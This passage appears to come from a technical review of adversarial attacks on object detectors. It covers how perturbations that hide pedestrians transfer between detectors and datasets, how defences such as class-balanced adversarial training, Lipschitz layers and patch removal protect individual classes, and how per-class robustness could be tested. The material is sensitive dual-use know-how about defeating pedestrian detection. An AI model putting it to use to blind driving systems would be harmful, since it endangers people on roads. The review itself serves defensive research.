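Detectors often share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features before any boxes or classes are assigned. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, perturbations transferred between detectors and segmentation models with similar networks, and between backbones of the same type but different depth. The backbone mattered more for transfer than the task did. But the classes most affected still differed between models, as the extra riders and motorcycles on Faster R-CNN showed. This would be expected if the perturbations disrupt the shared features and the later layers determine which classes are affected. However, the attacks were not designed to hide one class.

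Attacks designed for convolutional detectors work poorly on detection transformers. But the image-specific noise of Jayasundara and colleagues transfers between DETR-R50 and DINO-R50, two transformers with the same ResNet-50 backbone.

Several tests from 2026 measure how well attacks on pedestrian detection transfer between detectors. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded in 87.05% of cases on YOLOv2, but patches computed on YOLO models succeeded in only 3.81% to 29.90% of cases on Faster R-CNN. Success also depended on the direction of transfer, as it did for the classifiers in *CD-UAP*. Patches computed on the transformer D-DETR succeeded in about 74% of cases on YOLO models, compared with 16.19% to 61.90% for patches transferred from YOLO models to D-DETR. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also finds strong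 transfer between YOLO versions.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tests transfer across datasets instead. For each detector, it optimises a single pattern to hide pedestrians in infrared images from the FLIR v1_3 dataset, then applies that pattern unchanged to four other datasets. The table shows the success rates on two of these.

| Detector | Original dataset | MFNet | M3FD |
|---|---|---|---|
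| YOLOv3 | 62.42% | 77.01% | 34.27% |
| YOLOF | 86.45% | 95.83% | – |
| RetinaNet | – | – | 17.52% |
| Faster R-CNN | – | – | 74.80% |

*Thermal Topology Collapse* attributes the lower rates on M3FD to that dataset's more varied weather and recording conditions. The rise on MFNet shows that the success rate after transfer depends on the new images as well as the pattern. A pattern can't fit a new dataset better than the one it was optimised on, so the pedestrians in MFNet are presumably easier to hide. Comparing the transferred pattern with one optimised directly on MFNet would show how much the transfer lowers the success rate.

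All these success rates cover only pedestrians, so they don't show what happened to other classes. Wu and colleagues report that G-UAP transfers between detectors, but it is an untargeted attack and has no selectivity to measure. There is good evidence that damage can transfer between detectors, at least similar ones, but apparently no one has measured whether selectivity transfers too. The claim that selectivity is lost first is based on one group of classes in four image classifiers, with weaker support from segmentation.

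### A direct test on detectors

An experimenter would first need a pattern that is demonstrably selective on its own detector, which probably means computing it with a preservation term. The experimenter would add it, and the same untargeted and random-noise controls as in a test on a single detector, to new images and count how many clean detections of each class disappear in a series of other settings:

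1. the same detector, retrained from a different random start
2. a detector with the same type of backbone but a different way of producing boxes
3. a detector with a different backbone
4. the original detector on another dataset

Retraining the same detector is the mildest test of transfer. If the perturbation no longer hid only people after retraining, its selectivity would depend on the particular training run rather than on anything general about how detectors recognise people. Changing the backbone and the box-producing layers separately would show which of them the selectivity depends on.

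A weaker attack usually does less collateral damage, so selectivity on two detectors has to be compared at equal attack strength. Suppose the pattern hides 80% of people and 15% of cars on its own detector, but 40% of people and 12% of cars on another. The experimenter would lower the perturbation budget on the original detector until the attack hides only 40% of people there too, then measure the share of cars it hides. If that share is 5%, the transferred pattern does more than twice the collateral damage for the same effect on people. If it is still 12%, transfer has weakened the attack without making it less selective.

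Both figures need to be corrected using the random-noise results, because a less accurate detector may miss cars under any noise. The classes also have to match across datasets. COCO labels a cyclist "person", but a driving dataset may have a separate class for riders, so a pattern that hides everyone COCO labels "person" could seem less selective only because the new dataset labels riders separately.

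## Defences and whether they protect each class

Because mAP averages over classes, a defence can look strong even if it fails to protect one of them. If one of 20 classes falls from an AP of 80 to 0, the mAP falls by only 80/20 = 4 points. Few evaluations of detector defences report the per-class results that would reveal such a failure.

### Adversarial training and frequent classes

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from perturbed images. With θ for the detector's weights, δ for the noise and y for the true boxes and classes, the standard form is

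$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, an inner step attacks each training image, and an outer step adjusts the weights so that the detector still finds the objects. In 2019, Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang adapted this to single-pass detectors. Their method, MTD, computes two perturbations for each image, one that raises the classification loss and one that raises the error in the boxes. It then trains on whichever gives the larger total loss.

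*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) argues that the total loss is a poor guide for the attack. It averages the losses of all candidate boxes matched to an object. The loss of a single box has no upper limit, so one object can dominate the attack, as single images could with the unbounded losses in *CD-UAP*. A class with many boxes can also outweigh the rest, much as frequent classes can dominate the training of U-DOS. The detector is then trained little against attacks on the neglected objects.

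Chen and colleagues first cap the classification loss and the position loss of each box at 6. For the classification loss, the cap corresponds to a probability of $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, for the correct class. They then average within each class before averaging over classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(\hat{l}_{cls,j}+\hat{l}_{reg,j}\big)$$

C is the number of classes in the image, $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes of class c, and the two terms are the capped losses of box j. Balancing has no effect on an image with a single class. If nine boxes cover people and one covers a stop sign, balancing raises the sign's share of the weight from a tenth to half, so its box counts nine times as much as each person's box.

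Chen and colleagues call the resulting noise "universal" because one perturbation attacks all the objects in an image. They compute a new perturbation for each image, so it is image-specific in the usual sense. Their pseudocode for a faster version of the method uses the balanced loss only to compute the noise and updates the detector's weights with the ordinary loss, so frequent classes may still dominate what the detector learns.

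The table gives mAP for the SSD detector with a budget of 8. The first attack raises the ordinary classification loss, and the second raises the balanced loss.

| Training | VOC clean | VOC, ordinary attack | VOC, balanced attack | COCO clean | COCO, ordinary attack | COCO, balanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| MTD (fast version) | 46.6 | 22.1 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
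| Capped losses | 51.8 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Capped and balanced losses | 51.3 | 22.4 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

Balancing helps on COCO but not on PASCAL VOC. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of classes in most VOC images. But the balanced version loses about a third of the clean mAP on VOC and nearly half on COCO.

Chen and colleagues also report AP for each of the twenty VOC classes, so readers can check whether balancing protects the classes more evenly. The results below are for five of those classes under the balanced attack.

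| Class | Clean images only | Capped losses | Capped and balanced losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9.2 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Person | 1.6 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Dog | 0.0 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Cat | 0.0 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Cow | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Every class does better than it does without a defence. But adding balancing raises AP in only seven classes and lowers it in twelve, and the gap between the best and worst class grows from 36.7 to 40.2 points. Many of the changes are about one point and could be due to chance. The figures still don't support the claim that balanced training improves robustness evenly, at least on VOC. Chen and colleagues give no comparable table for COCO, where balancing raised the average.

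The evidence for their premise is also weak at this budget. On the undefended detector, MTD's attack left no class with an AP above 4, so it had hardly neglected any class. The attack with capped losses left bicycles at 9.2 and potted plants at 9.1. The balanced attack brought both down to almost zero but left cars at 9.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that such exceptions occur because these objects are usually large in the image.

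Adversarial training leaves similar gaps in image classifiers. *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy under attack differed by over 30 percentage points between classes. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training often increases differences in error between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) points to the average loss, which treats all classes alike although some have much closer neighbours than others. Cats, for example, are close to dogs, birds and deer but far from cars and trucks. The low AP of cows, cats and dogs in Chen and colleagues' results fits this account, but the AP of horses, 28.4, does not.

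The class-balanced detector has not been tested against a one-class universal perturbation. All the attacks in Chen and colleagues' evaluation use new noise for each image and target all classes. A later design, RobustDet, adapts the detector's convolutions according to whether the image appears to have been attacked. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, RobustDet has a higher mAP than MTD and class-balanced training on both clean and attacked images, but its mAP on attacked images is still at least 20 points lower than on clean ones.

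### Training against a fixed pattern

An attacker who can choose new noise for every image could use the same noise each time. The worst average loss from a universal perturbation therefore can't exceed the worst average loss from image-specific noise with the same budget. Ordinary adversarial training limits both, but it prepares a network for a stronger attacker than necessary, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

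*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) reduces this mismatch by dividing each training batch into heaps of s images and computing one perturbation for each heap. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. As s grows, each perturbation has to work on more images and becomes more like a universal one, while the amount of computation stays about the same. The method also caps the loss, in this paper at the value it reaches when the probability of the correct class falls to 0.2.

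They measure robustness by the smallest budget at which their attack finds a universal perturbation that causes errors on 75% of images for classification or 95% of pixels for segmentation. A better attack might need a smaller budget.

| Task | Clean score before | Clean score after | Budget needed before | Budget needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification | 93.25% | 90% | 14.9 | 44.1 |
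| ImageNet classification, 200 classes | 77.57% | 72.74% | 8.4 | 25.6 |
| Cityscapes segmentation (IoU) | 49.3% | about 45% | 8.5 | 47.8 |

On Cityscapes, ordinary adversarial training with a similar clean score reached only 25. The order reversed for image-specific noise meant to produce a fixed label map, which needed a budget of 5.9 to defeat the network with shared training and 11 to defeat the one with ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues argue that image-specific noise can erase existing edges, whereas a universal pattern can only add structure because it is fixed before the positions of the edges are known. Shared training mainly teaches the network to ignore added structure.

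Metzen also worked on the earlier pattern that hides pedestrians from a segmentation network, and Mummadi and colleagues mention its danger to emergency braking. But they test their defence only with untargeted noise and with noise that produces a fixed label map. The 95% criterion couldn't reveal a failure to protect pedestrians, because if pedestrians fill 1% of the picture, hiding all of them changes only 1% of the labels. A network could withstand untargeted noise up to a budget of 47.8 and still miss the pedestrians at a budget of 10. Mummadi and colleagues give no results by class that would rule this out, and they do not test detectors.

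Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, update the network and a universal perturbation together, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation updated this gradually can stay effective as the network changes. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* reports that a universal perturbation does not attack all classes equally, so training against it protects some classes better than others. Training with one perturbation per class improved both clean accuracy and robustness to universal attacks. Adapting this defence to a detector might help it resist patterns that hide one class, because it would be trained against such patterns.

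### Features that dominate a layer

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repair a trained classifier without computing any universal perturbations. They convert the activations of a layer into values $p_k$ that sum to 1, using a softmax, and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is high when many neurons contribute and low when a few dominate. Four neurons at 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while one at 0.97 and three at 0.01 each give 0.17. When Sun and colleagues added universal noise that forces a chosen label, entropy in the deep layers fell well below the level for clean images. They take this as a sign that a few features of the noise override those of the picture.

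Sun and colleagues' method changes clean images in small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, then fine-tunes the classifier to give these images their correct labels. It uses at most 5% of the training data. Across seven classifiers, the share of images that received the attacker's label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. When the attacker computed new patterns on six of the repaired classifiers, the success rate rose to 23.6% on average and 40.9% on the worst one. Sun and colleagues call this a very low level, which understates the worst case.

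Untargeted noise is harder to stop than targeted noise. On the same six classifiers, the defence cut its success rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but on one of them the rate stayed at 55.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a different entropy pattern. For that classifier, clean and perturbed images did not clearly differ in entropy. A pattern that hides people also doesn't have to produce a particular label, so it may resemble the untargeted case more than the targeted one. Sun and colleagues do not test such a pattern or a detector, and their success rates are averages over images of many classes.

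### Limiting how fast scores can change

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, build the defence into the detector's layers instead of its training images. A function g is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The bound for a chain of layers is the product of the bounds for each layer. Lébé and colleagues rebuild most of SSD from layers with L = 1, but leave the part that predicts box positions unconstrained. The bound on the class scores applies whichever class an attacker chooses, but it doesn't protect all classes equally, because an object detected just above the confidence threshold can disappear after a much smaller change than one detected with near certainty. Lébé and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the detections.

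The detector was tested with six image-specific attacks, including the vanishing attack of Chow and colleagues. The table gives the mAP under the vanishing attack. SLipSSD is a variant with a looser bound.

| Dataset and budget | SSD: clean / attacked | SLipSSD: clean / attacked | LipSSD: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3.0 | 78.7 / 2.2 | 65.1 / 19.5 | 56.6 / 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | 79.8 / 32.7 | 80.0 / 76.3 | 76.8 / 75.9 |
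| LARD, 1.0 | 95.1 / 16.0 | 95.4 / 24.4 | 94.8 / 47.7 |

These budgets limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, so they are not comparable with the budgets of most universal attacks. On VOC, the input has 300 × 300 × 3 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that changes every value by 10/255 has an L2 norm of about 20, nearly seven times the budget of 3.0. On the larger KITTI images, the same noise would have a norm of about 70, compared with a budget of 1.0. The results therefore provide little evidence about resistance to a pattern as strong as Teli and Oh's.

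Lébé and colleagues do not report AP by class, but the KITTI average still gives some information because it covers only three classes (cars, cyclists and pedestrians). LipSSD's mAP falls by 0.9 points, a total of 2.7 points of AP across the three classes, so no class can have lost more than that unless another gained. With a budget of 3.0, the mAP falls to 64.9, and the total loss of about 36 points could all be in the pedestrian class. LARD has a single class, runways, so its mAP is that class's AP, but an attack that hides runways has no other class to preserve.

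Adversarial training can be combined with the Lipschitz constraint. On VOC with a budget of 5.0, SSD with MTD training reached an mAP of 33.1 under the vanishing attack, and SLipSSD with the same training reached 34.7. A single class falling from an AP of 32 to 0 would lower the mAP by the same 1.6 points, so the better average doesn't establish better protection for people. SLipSSD's advantage was larger under the mislabelling attack (53.7 against 38.4), which neither model had been trained on. This matters because adversarial training often adapts too closely to one kind of attack, as *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found with a stop-sign detector.

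### Patch defences tested on people

Tests of patch defences come closer to one-class universal attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven defences on eleven detectors, using universal patches that hide people. Most of the defences try to locate and remove the patch. Without a defence, person AP averaged 30.74. The table gives the average for four of the defences and the lowest result for any combination of patch and detector.

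| Defence | Average person AP | Lowest person AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |

The three best defences differ by less than one point on average but by almost 15 points in their worst cases, so an average over attacks can hide failures, as an average over classes does. Zheng and colleagues also found that attackers who know the defence can substantially bypass many of these methods, though PAD remained relatively robust. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches. If a defence then erases the supposed patches, it can hide those people from the detector.

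The main results cover only people, so they don't show whether a defence preserves detection of cars or bicycles. *ARMOR* (2026), a patch defence for aerial images, also measures only one class, cars. Saha and colleagues, whose defence limits spatial context in training, have come closest to a class-by-class test, because they attacked each of the twenty VOC classes separately with universal patches.

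Defences that locate and erase a patch are unlikely to work against noise over the whole image, because there is no separate region to remove. An experimenter could test any other defence directly by computing a new pattern to hide each class from the defended detector, then tabulating every class's AP under each pattern, as for an undefended detector. The lowest AP that any class has under its own pattern would show how well the defence protects the class that is easiest to hide.
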